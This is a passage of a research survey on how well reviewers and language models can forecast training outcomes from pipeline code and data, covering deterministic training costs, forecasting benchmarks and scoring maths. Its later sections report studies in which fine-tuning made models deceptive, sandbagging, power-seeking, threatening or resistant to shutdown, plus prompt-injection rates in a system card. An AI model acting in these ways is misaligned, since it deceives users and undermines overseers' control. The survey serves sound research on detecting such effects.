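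Requiring runs to produce identical weights usually slows training, because the chips can no longer add numbers in the fastest order. The slowdown depends on the operation. For a plain sum on three types of GPU, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found fixed-order methods that were at most 8% slower than adding in any order, and on one GPU a fixed-order method was the fastest. But training their graph network took 0.48 seconds with the deterministic version of the one operation that varied, and 0.18 seconds with the nondeterministic version. They also got an error when they requested a deterministic version of another operation, and they warn that PyTorch's documentation on which operations are deterministic may be wrong or incomplete.

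According to *DASH* (2026), companies that train large language models increasingly insist on bitwise-identical runs. The paper's new schedule for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, makes the slowest deterministic step in attention up to 1.28 times faster. Reinforcement learning also requires repeatable text generation, because the model trains on its own answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how developers roughly halved the overhead of repeatable generation and then extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. It concludes that exact reproducibility of large models is a tractable engineering problem.

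| What became exactly repeatable | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPU library for a small image model | About 15% slower | Summers and Dinneen |
| One operation in a graph network | 2.7 times the training time | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
| Attention in language model training | Up to 37.9% lower throughput | *DASH* |
| Text generation | 61.5% of throughput at first, later about 34% | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* |
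| Small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times the time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor | Srivastava and colleagues |
| A 1.6-billion-weight model on processors and GPUs from several makers | About 5 times the cost | Donaghy and colleagues |

These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added or ranked precisely. OPEN-1B's fivefold overhead comes from making results agree across very different hardware, which a company that only wants to repeat its own runs doesn't need. Because of this overhead, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model, and OPEN-1B does worse on benchmarks.

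### The noise ceiling

Run-to-run variation limits how well anyone can forecast the outcome of training. Let $Y$ be the outcome of one run, such as the model's accuracy, and let $\mu_p$ be the average outcome over many runs of pipeline $p$. Then $Y = \mu_p + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the luck of the run, with an average of zero for every pipeline and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Across a collection of pipelines, the total variance is

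$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(\mu_p) + \sigma^2$$

and the share due to run-to-run variation is $v = \sigma^2 / \operatorname{Var}(Y)$. A forecast $f(p)$ that uses only the pipeline can't depend on $\varepsilon$, so its average squared error is

$$E\big[(Y - f(p))^2\big] = E\big[(\mu_p - f(p))^2\big] + \sigma^2 \ge \sigma^2 = v \operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

The share of variance that the forecast explains is one minus the ratio of this error to $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$, so it is at most $1 - v$ even if the forecaster knows every $\mu_p$ exactly. The correlation between forecast and outcome is at most $\sqrt{1 - v}$. This matches the limit from classical test theory, where $1 - v$ is the reliability of the outcome.

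The ceiling depends on how much the pipelines in the collection differ in average accuracy. Summers and Dinneen measured a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.25 percentage points. With a value of 0.25, if the pipelines' average accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then $v = 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.2$, and a perfect forecaster can explain 80% of the variance. If the pipelines are close variants whose averages have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, $v$ rises to 0.86 and the ceiling falls to 14%. Averaging ten runs of each pipeline divides $\sigma^2$ by ten, which raises the 14% ceiling to about 62%.

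A similar limit applies when a reviewer forecasts which of two pipelines will do better. Suppose one is truly better by 0.1 points and someone trains each of them once. The difference between the two results has a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$ points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the better pipeline scores higher only 61% of the time, so a reviewer who always picks it will be right only that often. A test of forecasting skill should report this figure next to the reviewer's score, because a good forecaster will look mediocre without it.

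If the seed and the order of every sum are part of the pipeline, each pipeline has only one possible outcome, so $v$ is zero and determinism in principle removes the ceiling. But a reviewer still can't tell from reading whether seed 7 will turn out better than seed 8. Training magnifies a change in one weight so strongly that she would in effect have to run the pipeline to find out. A fair test of a reviewer who only reads should therefore still compare her forecast with the average over several seeds.

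### Repeatable but impossible to understand

Determinism is a precondition for only part of review. A reviewer's findings apply to a released model only if the code and data she read produced it. Deterministic training lets her confirm this with an exact rerun instead of relying on the company's word. She doesn't need exact reruns to read the code, find a fault in it or forecast an average result.

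Exact reruns also don't show that anyone can understand the pipeline. If an engineer replaced every variable name in the billing chatbot's code with random letters and deleted all the comments, the computer would still do the same arithmetic in the same order, so the weights and their hash would stay the same. But a reviewer would need much longer to follow the code. Exact reruns don't show that the pipeline is correct either. Semmelrock and colleagues note that results that repeat reliably can still be wrong because of errors in the code or data. For example, training with the loss function that averages over questions and filler would produce the same faulty model every time.

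The company could also store a fixed copy of the grading model and make its scores exactly repeatable. Every run would then produce the same chatbot, but reading the files still wouldn't show which answers the grader scores highly.

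## Forecasting training scores from code and experiment descriptions

A direct way to find out how much a reviewer can tell from a pipeline's files is to ask her to predict the result of a training run, then run the pipeline and check. The test needs no answer key or seeded defects. It also covers faults that nobody knows about, because a reviewer who misses a silent defect that makes the model worse will make too optimistic a forecast.

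In most published tests of this kind, language models make the forecasts, and the outcome they predict is nearly always a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest forecast is a pairwise choice, in which the reviewer says which of two pipelines will do better. Guessing gets half of these right. A choice doesn't reveal whether she expects a large difference or a tiny one, so some studies ask for a number. Suppose she predicts how five changes to the billing chatbot's pipeline will affect its accuracy, in percentage points:

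| Change | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1,000 more support tickets | +1 | +4 |
| Remove duplicate tickets | +2 | +2 |
| Rename the variables | 0 | 0 |
| Make one pass over the data instead of three | −2 | −2 |
| Raise the filter from 20 words to 40 | −1 | −4 |

One way to score these forecasts is to plot the predicted changes $f_i$ against the actual changes $a_i$ and fit a straight line. Both columns average zero here, so the formulas are short:

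$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum a_i f_i}{\sum a_i^2} = \frac{16}{40} = 0.4 \qquad\qquad R^2 = \frac{\left(\sum a_i f_i\right)^2}{\sum a_i^2 \sum f_i^2} = \frac{256}{40 \times 10} = 0.64$$

$R^2$ is the square of the correlation. It is 1 if all the points lie on a sloping line and 0 if the predictions have no linear relation to the results. The slope shows how large the predictions are relative to the actual changes. If she had doubled every prediction, the slope would be 0.8 and $R^2$ would still be 0.64. $R^2$ therefore measures how well she separates good changes from bad ones, even if all her predictions are too small.

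She also got every direction right, and would have been right in 8 of the 10 possible pairwise choices.

### Choosing between two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. The forecaster read a summary of each idea, with the results removed, and predicted which would do better on more of the listed benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model.

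GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, even with a tool that searched earlier papers, and other leading models of the time did about as badly. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 got 77%. Fine-tuning the weaker GPT-3.5 on the same pairs only raised its accuracy from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the pairs don't seem to contain an easy shortcut.

The untuned models may have had a little more skill than these figures suggest. Wen and colleagues showed each model every pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted the pair as wrong if the answer changed. A model that answered at random each time would have scored only 25%.

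They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to judge 45 of the harder pairs from their field. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 60.0% when counting only the most accurate person on each topic, chosen after the results were known, and 64.4% for the trained system.

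With 45 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7.5 points, so the sample is too small to establish how good experts are. The system's own result is barely distinguishable from chance. Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had guessed at random. They tended to expect the same ideas to win, but those ideas won no more often than the others.

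Wen and colleagues found that the system's 77% accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won. This matters because papers usually report that their own new method beats an older one, so a model could do well by spotting the new method. Accuracy did depend somewhat on other features. Across 289 possible shortcuts, such as favouring specialised ideas, it averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% on the rest. On unpublished ideas, the system got 21 of 33 pairs right, but that sample is too small to confirm much.

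These forecasters all worked from summaries, but *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used complete programs, which AI agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks. The better of two models, DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the higher-scoring program in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs. Always picking the more complex program was correct in 50.8%.

This study also tested whether the model predicts better when it is given a written report on the data, with facts such as how rare one of the categories was. The model got 56.7% right with only the task description and code, and 61.3% with the report added; guessing would get 50%. A report on unrelated data made almost no difference (56.8%), so the gain came from the facts in the report. This suggests that reviewers who get only the code miss a good deal of what determines the outcome.

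The model did much worse when it had to rank a whole list of programs. It put the best one first only 31.1% of the time.

### Predicting the size of a change

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested numerical predictions of scores. It used eight small tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and estimating taxi fares, from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Three language models proposed changes to a working program and then carried them out. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score, and the other half were meant to lower it while looking reasonable.

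Five models then tried to predict the new score for each change. They received the task, the current program and its score, a description of the change, and the exact code edit. Some runs failed, leaving 269 changes. Because the tasks use different scales, the researchers measured every score change in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task.

| Forecaster | $R^2$ | Slope | Direction right | $R^2$ / slope |
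|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

Opus 5.5 did best. Bansal and colleagues estimate that someone who always ran the change it ranked highest would get about 70% of the gain from the best change.

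The 82% for direction is less impressive given that a rule assuming every change did what its proposer intended would have been right about three-quarters of the time. Of the changes meant to improve the score, 52% to 88% did so, depending on which model proposed them. Of those meant to lower it, 15% to 27% raised it instead. The forecasters weren't told the intention, but an experienced reader could often guess it.

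Every slope is below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. For example, when the actual change was 2σ, Opus 5.5's prediction averaged about 1.2σ. This is true, but it isn't a reason to scale the predictions up. The largest changes are partly due to things no forecaster could have seen, so a good forecast of them will usually be too small. A forecaster who makes the best possible use of limited information has a slope equal to her $R^2$, and each of the five models has a slope higher than its own $R^2$.

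A better check is to fit a line for actual changes against predicted ones. Its slope is $R^2$ divided by the original slope, and is shown in the last column of the table. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1σ, the actual change averaged about 0.8σ, so its predictions were slightly too large given the information behind them. For the reviewer in the chatbot example, the slope is 0.64/0.4 = 1.6. Actual changes averaged 1.6 times what she predicted, so she was too cautious.

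Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 on detecting abusive comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Some of this variation is chance, because each task had only about 34 changes.

Two examples show what a forecaster can and can't foresee. In a task about predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed, one change added a column showing whether the giver's username was known. Accuracy rose by 2.75σ, and Opus 5.5 had predicted 2.96σ. The column presumably reveals many of the answers, which a forecaster can work out by thinking about where the data come from. In the dog-breed task, one change made a penalty on large weights ten times stronger while setting the model's starting point. GPT-6 Astra had proposed it to make the score worse, and Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ. The best strength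 for such a penalty depends on the data and is hard to judge without trying it.

### How much the code helps

Bansal and colleagues repeated the test, giving the models only the description of the change and not the code edit. $R^2$ fell for the three strongest models and hardly changed for the other two. This is some evidence that reading the code helps a capable forecaster, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The only gain clearly larger than chance was Opus 5.5's improvement when it was given the edit, a summary of the data and 20 rows of the dataset in addition to the description.

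The comparison also provides little evidence about how much code in general helps forecasts. Judging by the published prompts, the models still received the complete current program when the edit was withheld. The descriptions were detailed enough for another engineer to follow, so the edit may have added little. When two models carried out the same 66 changes, their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 changes, including 25 with identical results. A test of how much code matters to forecasts would have to withhold the whole program.

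Each change in the study was run only once, so nobody knows how high an $R^2$ was possible given run-to-run variation. The tasks were also tiny, with a limit of 15 minutes per run, and none involved training a large language model.

### Forecasts compared with reruns

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated how accurate a forecast could be. It measures how well AI systems and people choose experiments in AI research. One model or person designs the experiments, and a separate coding model runs them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing.

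From four of the tasks, they took 1,173 experiments and asked models to predict the score of each one. The forecaster received the task, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments from the same project. It didn't get any experiment code. The measure of error was

$$\frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between consecutive earlier scores}}$$

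with a maximum of 2 for any one forecast. If the earlier scores were 70, 74 and 72, the average change is 3. A forecast of 75 when the next score is 78 then has an error of 1.

Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the lowest achievable error by repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds. Even a forecaster who knew the average result of every experiment would have an error of about 0.211. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and this limit, which corresponds to an error of roughly 0.41. Measured from 0.561, they have closed about 43% of the gap.

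The real limit is probably higher than 0.211, because the reruns didn't account for the different ways the coding model could implement the same description. So the models may be closer to the best possible forecast than they appear. But the error has fallen by only about 0.05 per year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030, but they fitted their curve to a small number of models.

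### Failures that show in the code

*TasteVal* left out experiments that failed, but a reader can sometimes foresee a failure. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 4 billion weights to predict everything a program prints when it runs, including error messages, the training log and the final validation score. The model's input was the full program, a summary of the data, the list of installed libraries and the time limit. The researchers trained it on 497,056 programs that AI agents wrote for 17 Kaggle tasks. More than half of these programs crashed.

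On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, its prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training. A prediction counted as a match if another language model judged it equivalent to the real output. The table shows how often each model predicted the right type of outcome.

| Actual outcome | Programs | *MLE-World* | DeepSeek |
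|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without an error | 525 | 95.6% | 59.6% |
| Code breaks the rules of Python | 161 | 100% | 66.5% |
| Undefined name | 115 | 98.3% | 90.4% |
| Failed import from a library | 38 | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| Missing file | 43 | 83.7% | 72.1% |
| Unsuitable value | 230 | 78.3% | 53.0% |
| Ran out of time | 81 | 61.7% | 21.0% |
| Position outside a list or array | 26 | 50.0% | 46.2% |

Ko and colleagues say that the prediction errors depend on what is visible in the input, not on how common each failure was in training. A missing bracket or an undefined name can be seen in the text. But whether a program tries to read the eleventh item of a ten-item list can depend on the data, and whether it finishes in time depends on the size of the model and dataset and the speed of the chip. These failures are also hard for a human reader to predict from the text.

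The small model also predicted the final validation score to within 5% for 78.1% of the programs that had one. Some of this accuracy came from familiarity with the tasks, because giving the typical score for each task would have been right 55.2% of the time. On three tasks it hadn't trained on, the model's match with the full output fell to 53.3%.

Crashes are the least worrying failures for a reviewer, and a run with a silent defect would count as error-free. A good forecast of the score could still help her find such a defect. If she expected the chatbot to reach 80% and it reached 70%, either she had misunderstood the pipeline or the pipeline had a fault, so she would have a reason to investigate.

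### Reading compared with experience

The experiments closest to real language-model training come from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They assembled 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings, most of them with models of 100 million to 190 million weights and one with a model of 7 billion. A forecaster, by default Claude Opus 5, predicted the gain from a specific change to a setting's code or configuration, given descriptions of the setting and the change. They scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which compares their order with the order of the results.

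Without any past results, the correlation averaged 0.51 over five settings. When the forecaster received records of other experiments in the same setting, the average rose to 0.77. Results from different settings also raised the average, from 0.63 to 0.73 over five pretraining settings. On one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

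A reviewer's forecasts may therefore depend more on what she knows about earlier runs than on how carefully she reads. In the reviewability function $R(M, r, b, Q)$, a record of past experiments belongs to the materials $M$ if the company hands it over, and to the reviewer $r$ if she already knows it. A fair comparison of two pipelines must hold both constant. Otherwise, a pipeline with a long, well-kept history could seem clearer than one with better code.

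Past results can also mislead someone who doesn't read the pipeline. One change tried a variant of Muon, an optimiser. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method that copied those results predicted a gain of 0.018. But this pipeline already used Muon, and the change made the loss measure worse by 0.036. The language model, which was given the description of the setting but no past results, predicted that the measure would get worse by 0.035.

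### Forecasting loss with scaling laws

People can forecast one outcome of training quite well without understanding the code at all. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the final loss of a large language model from the losses of smaller ones. The most widely used form is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the amount of training data. The other five numbers come from fitting the formula to small runs. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became.

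Suppose $E$ is 1.8, both exponents are 1/3, and the other two terms are 1.0 and 0.8 for a small model, giving a loss of 3.6. With 1,000 times as many weights and 1,000 times as much data, each of those two terms is ten times smaller, so the forecast loss is 1.8 + 0.1 + 0.08 = 1.98. The large run would need about a million times as much computation, because computation grows with the product of $N$ and $D$.

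The forecaster needs only the size, data and loss of each small run, so she could make the same forecast if the pipeline's code were unreadable, and probably if it had a silent defect. For example, if every small version of the billing chatbot averaged its loss over questions and filler, the formula would predict the large version's loss averaged in the same faulty way.

Even this forecast takes more work than applying the formula. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recount that the two best-known studies disagreed about how fast the number of weights should grow relative to the data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the number of weights should grow much faster, so developers trained early language models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to methodological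 details, including how well each team tuned the settings of its small models.

To measure the effect of tuning, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million weights and used them to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 the law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are sensitive to their settings. At 4 million weights, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. For the 4-million-weight model, four random tries therefore have a $1 - 0.921^4 \approx 28\%$ chance of including a combination that good, and 16 tries have a 73% chance.

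### From loss to task performance

A company usually cares more about what a model can do than about its loss. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if their designs differ, as long as they were trained on the same data. Many of a reviewer's questions don't meet that condition because they involve changes to the data recipe, which can give models with the same loss different abilities.

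Predicting performance on a particular task at a larger scale is harder still. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend only 39% of the time, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes how some tasks improve steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse.

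According to that paper, part of the problem is that averaging the loss over all tokens hides whether the model is improving on the tokens that matter for a task. Its alternative is a neural network that predicts a task's future accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracies so far. Over 66 tasks, the network did 44% better on average than the standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss. But the network is trained to extrapolate curves and doesn't explain why performance changes, so its better predictions aren't evidence that anyone understands the pipeline.

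### Tests of people and of large runs

None of these studies gave people the full code of a training pipeline and asked them to predict the result. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study read short summaries. *TasteVal* recruited 24 experts to design experiments, but its forecasting results cover only models. Forecasts by language models are useful evidence about what information the materials contain, but they don't show what a human reviewer can learn from those materials.

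A suitable test could use pairs of small fine-tuning pipelines. One group of engineers would read only a description of how the pipelines in each pair differ, and another would also get the code and data. Both groups would have two hours and no access to past results. The gap between their forecasting scores would show how much the code and data help a human reader.

The test would need many more than 45 pairs. An examiner needs about 190 to have an 80% chance of telling a reviewer who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses. Having ten reviewers judge the same 19 pairs would not be enough, because people tend to make the same mistakes, as the NLP researchers did.

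Evidence on large runs is also missing. The experiments in Wang and colleagues' collection used at most about 400 chip-hours each, while Gensyn's small open model, OPEN-1B, took about 34,000. A company can't train a frontier model 190 times to score a reviewer's forecasts. It could ask reviewers to record predictions before each large run and collect the results over several years, but the reviewers and pipelines would change in the meantime.

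### What a benchmark score leaves out

Forecasting a benchmark score is a weaker test of review than forecasting how the model will behave, because the reviewer already knows which outcome to think about. Developers usually choose a change to improve that outcome, so the reviewer can often guess which way the score will move. In a series of experiments, the previous score also predicts the next one fairly well.

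A score also combines many answers into one number. Suppose two versions of the billing chatbot each answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly. On the other 20, one version says that it doesn't know, and the other invents a refund policy. A reviewer could correctly predict 80% for both without noticing the filter that removed the "I don't know" answers. The benchmark doesn't cover some other changes in behaviour at all, so she would have to think of those questions herself.

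## Forecasting a model's behaviour from its training data

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects that don't appear in its training data. Several recent studies have tested how well people and language models can forecast these side effects by reading the data. So far, people have done poorly and models have had mixed results.

### Side effects that nobody expected

The best-known case of training data having an unexpected effect dates from 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security holes. The models wrote insecure code, as a reader of the data would expect, but they also gave harmful or deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming. This effect is now known as emergent misalignment. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists other examples, including a set of outdated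 bird names that led a model to behave as if it were the 19th century.

A reviewer could have rejected the insecure code without foreseeing its effect on the model. When Ye and colleagues had a language model judge which datasets looked like ordinary training data, it rated the insecure code far below a real dataset. But a reader would have missed how far the effect spreads.

The size of the effect also depends on the model, and a reviewer can easily attribute it to the wrong feature of the data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. The model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of hostile prompts before fine-tuning, 45.40% after fine-tuning on the insecure code, and 47.85% after fine-tuning on the secure code. Someone who had tested only the insecure code would probably have attributed the whole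 rise to its security holes.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a report on the model's abilities and safety), Anthropic says it trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, on business skills and on resisting hostile AI agents. It then found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left the training out of Opus 4.8. The new model didn't show the same misbehaviour in a simulated retail business, but it earned less, because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

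The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new model is also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. On one measure, the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.07% to 0.26%. He suspects that removing the training caused this, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

The system card doesn't describe the training material or report that anyone read it and predicted no harm. The Opus case is therefore evidence that a pipeline can surprise its own developer, but it doesn't measure how well people can forecast a model's behaviour by reading its training data.

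### Two scores for a probability

Measuring this requires many forecasts. Suppose a reviewer reads the billing chatbot's training data and estimates the probability of each of five side effects. The company then trains the model and tests for them.

| Side effect | Forecast | Occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters customers more | 0.7 | Yes |
| Hides uncertainty more | 0.4 | Yes |
| Refuses more harmless questions | 0.5 | No |
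| Invents more sources | 0.2 | No |
| Resists being switched off | 0.1 | No |

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the effect occurred and 0 if it didn't:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{0.09 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01}{5} = 0.15$$

Lower is better. Answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen effect that occurred had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't. There are 2 × 3 = 6 such pairs here, and she ordered all of them correctly except one, where she rated hiding uncertainty below refusals. Her AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

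If she had halved all her forecasts, their order and the AUROC would have stayed the same, but the Brier score would have worsened to 0.23. AUROC is the right score for a company that only wants to know which datasets to examine first, but one that wants to reject every dataset with more than a 10% risk also needs forecasts with a good Brier score.

A Brier score also needs a suitable baseline. If 22% of effects occur, someone who knows that rate and forecasts 22% every time scores 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17 without reading the training data.

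### Sixteen kinds of misbehaviour

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the largest test of this kind, with more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of misbehaviour, and asks for the probability that training the model on the dataset would make the misbehaviour meaningfully more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery, seeking power and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

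Ten of the datasets each show one fault in one field, such as finance answers that give exact predictions without expressing any doubt. Six contain correct answers to ordinary questions. The other 16 are real chat collections, most with bad examples mixed in at rates of 10% to 50%.

To decide whether a misbehaviour had become more common, the researchers used 200 multiple-choice questions for each type. Every question has four answers, exactly one of them bad, and each model answered it 20 times before and after training. An increase had to pass two tests. First, it had to be statistically significant when the researchers compared the model with its earlier self question by question. With 200 questions, a rise of half a percentage point can pass. The rise therefore also had to exceed

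$$\text{threshold} = m + K s$$

Here $m$ is the average change in the same model's rate of bad answers after training on each of the six harmless datasets, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those six changes. The researchers set $K$ for each model so that harmless data would rarely pass. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of flattering answers by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and $K$ is 2. The threshold is then 1.5 points, and a dataset that raises the rate by 1.2 points counts as having no effect. The second test matters because any fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour a little.

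The final exam had 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets that the forecasters hadn't trained on. The misbehaviour increased in 95 of the questions, or 22%.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Each model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 17 prompted models | 0.653 | not given |
| Inkling, an open model, without special training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
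| Inkling, fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Trained formula using the same four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| Always 22% (arithmetic) | 0.5 | 0.173 |

A language model that simply read 100 training examples and gave a probability did badly. The best forecaster breaks the problem into four signals:

- how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier training runs on other datasets;
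- how consistently the new dataset shows this misbehaviour, according to a language model that searches the data and writes a report, and another that scores the report;
- the highest such score for any of the 16 misbehaviours;
- how often the model chose the bad answers before training.

A logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight per signal, turns these signals into a probability. It relies almost entirely on the third signal, which correlates at 0.79 with how many kinds of misbehaviour increase after training. So the most useful fact about a dataset is how bad its worst pattern is, whatever the reviewer's question. The fourth signal is nearly useless on its own.

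GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the risks almost as well as the formula when given the same signals, but its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 22% forecast. Part of the reason may be that the prompts described the labelling rule in words but didn't give the threshold for each model, while the formula was fitted to labelled outcomes. The formula scored 0.134, an improvement of about 23% on the constant forecast's 0.173, but most of the uncertainty remains.

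The 426 questions were also less varied than their number suggests, since they came from 27 fine-tuned models and six of the nine datasets were versions of the same chat collection. Chen and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 0.03 for the AUROC by resampling the questions as if they were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The result stayed near 0.80 when they split the models and datasets at random, which is reassuring.

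In a further experiment, the researchers used the forecasts to find and delete suspicious examples from a real chat collection. Models trained on the remaining examples picked fewer bad answers to multiple-choice questions than models trained on the whole collection. The benefit was less clear in long, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, where the measured rise in misbehaviour was 0.09 with the deletions and 0.13 without, and the margins of error overlapped. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples and all the training was supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to larger datasets or to reinforcement learning.

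In most of the harmful datasets, the misbehaviour is also visible in the text. The deceptive journalism examples contain deception, even if a safety filter wouldn't flag them. Forecasting is harder when the text contains no trace of the behaviour.

### Researchers against a language model

Ye and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, collected 6,575 datasets of this harder kind. Each has about 150 examples and makes a small model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or speaking as if from the 19th century. They favoured datasets that look ordinary but have effects readers don't expect. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

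The team asked 25 machine learning researchers to read nine datasets each and pick from the list of eight the behaviour that each dataset produces. The researchers saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. One of the nine datasets was an attention check in which the behaviour was easy to see. Excluding the four people who got it wrong left 21 people and 168 predictions, with a median time of 2.6 minutes per prediction.

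The researchers were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for random guessing, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%. Chance is so high because Ye and colleagues discovered after the study that most of the datasets produce several of the eight behaviours. They decided to accept any behaviour that a dataset produces, not just the one it was meant to produce. Under the original rule, the scores are much lower:

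| What counts as right | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Always "resists shutdown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset produces | 50% | 63% | 86% | 67% |
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

The last column comes from two facts about the study: 67% of its datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, and each of the eight behaviours was the intended one for eight of the 64 datasets. Under the looser rule, a person who always answered "resists shutdown" without reading anything would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited, because it usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour, and most of its other correct answers were of this kind.

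On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the researchers score 0.26 under the looser rule and 0.10 under the stricter one, while the model scores 0.72 and 0.51. The model scores higher under both rules, but a company deciding whether to rely on human readers would draw a different conclusion from 63% than from 21%.

Neither rule is quite fair. The strict one marks a reader wrong for naming a real side effect, while the loose one rewards knowledge of what fine-tuning does in general. Ye and colleagues think resistance to shutdown is so common because their fine-tuning makes the model engage with questions about shutdown that it used to answer with a stock disclaimer. They counted a behaviour as produced if its rate rose above the untrained model's. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not compare the rise with the drift from harmless training. It would be better to ask the reader for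 a probability for each of the eight behaviours, score all eight, and report the result beside that of a forecaster who knows only how common each behaviour is.

The study does show some human skill. If the 168 predictions were independent, both of the researchers' scores would be more than three standard errors above chance. People were also right more often when they felt more confident. Among datasets that were equally hard for language models, people did worst on the most natural-looking ones, scoring 7 points above chance, compared with 22 points on the least natural-looking.

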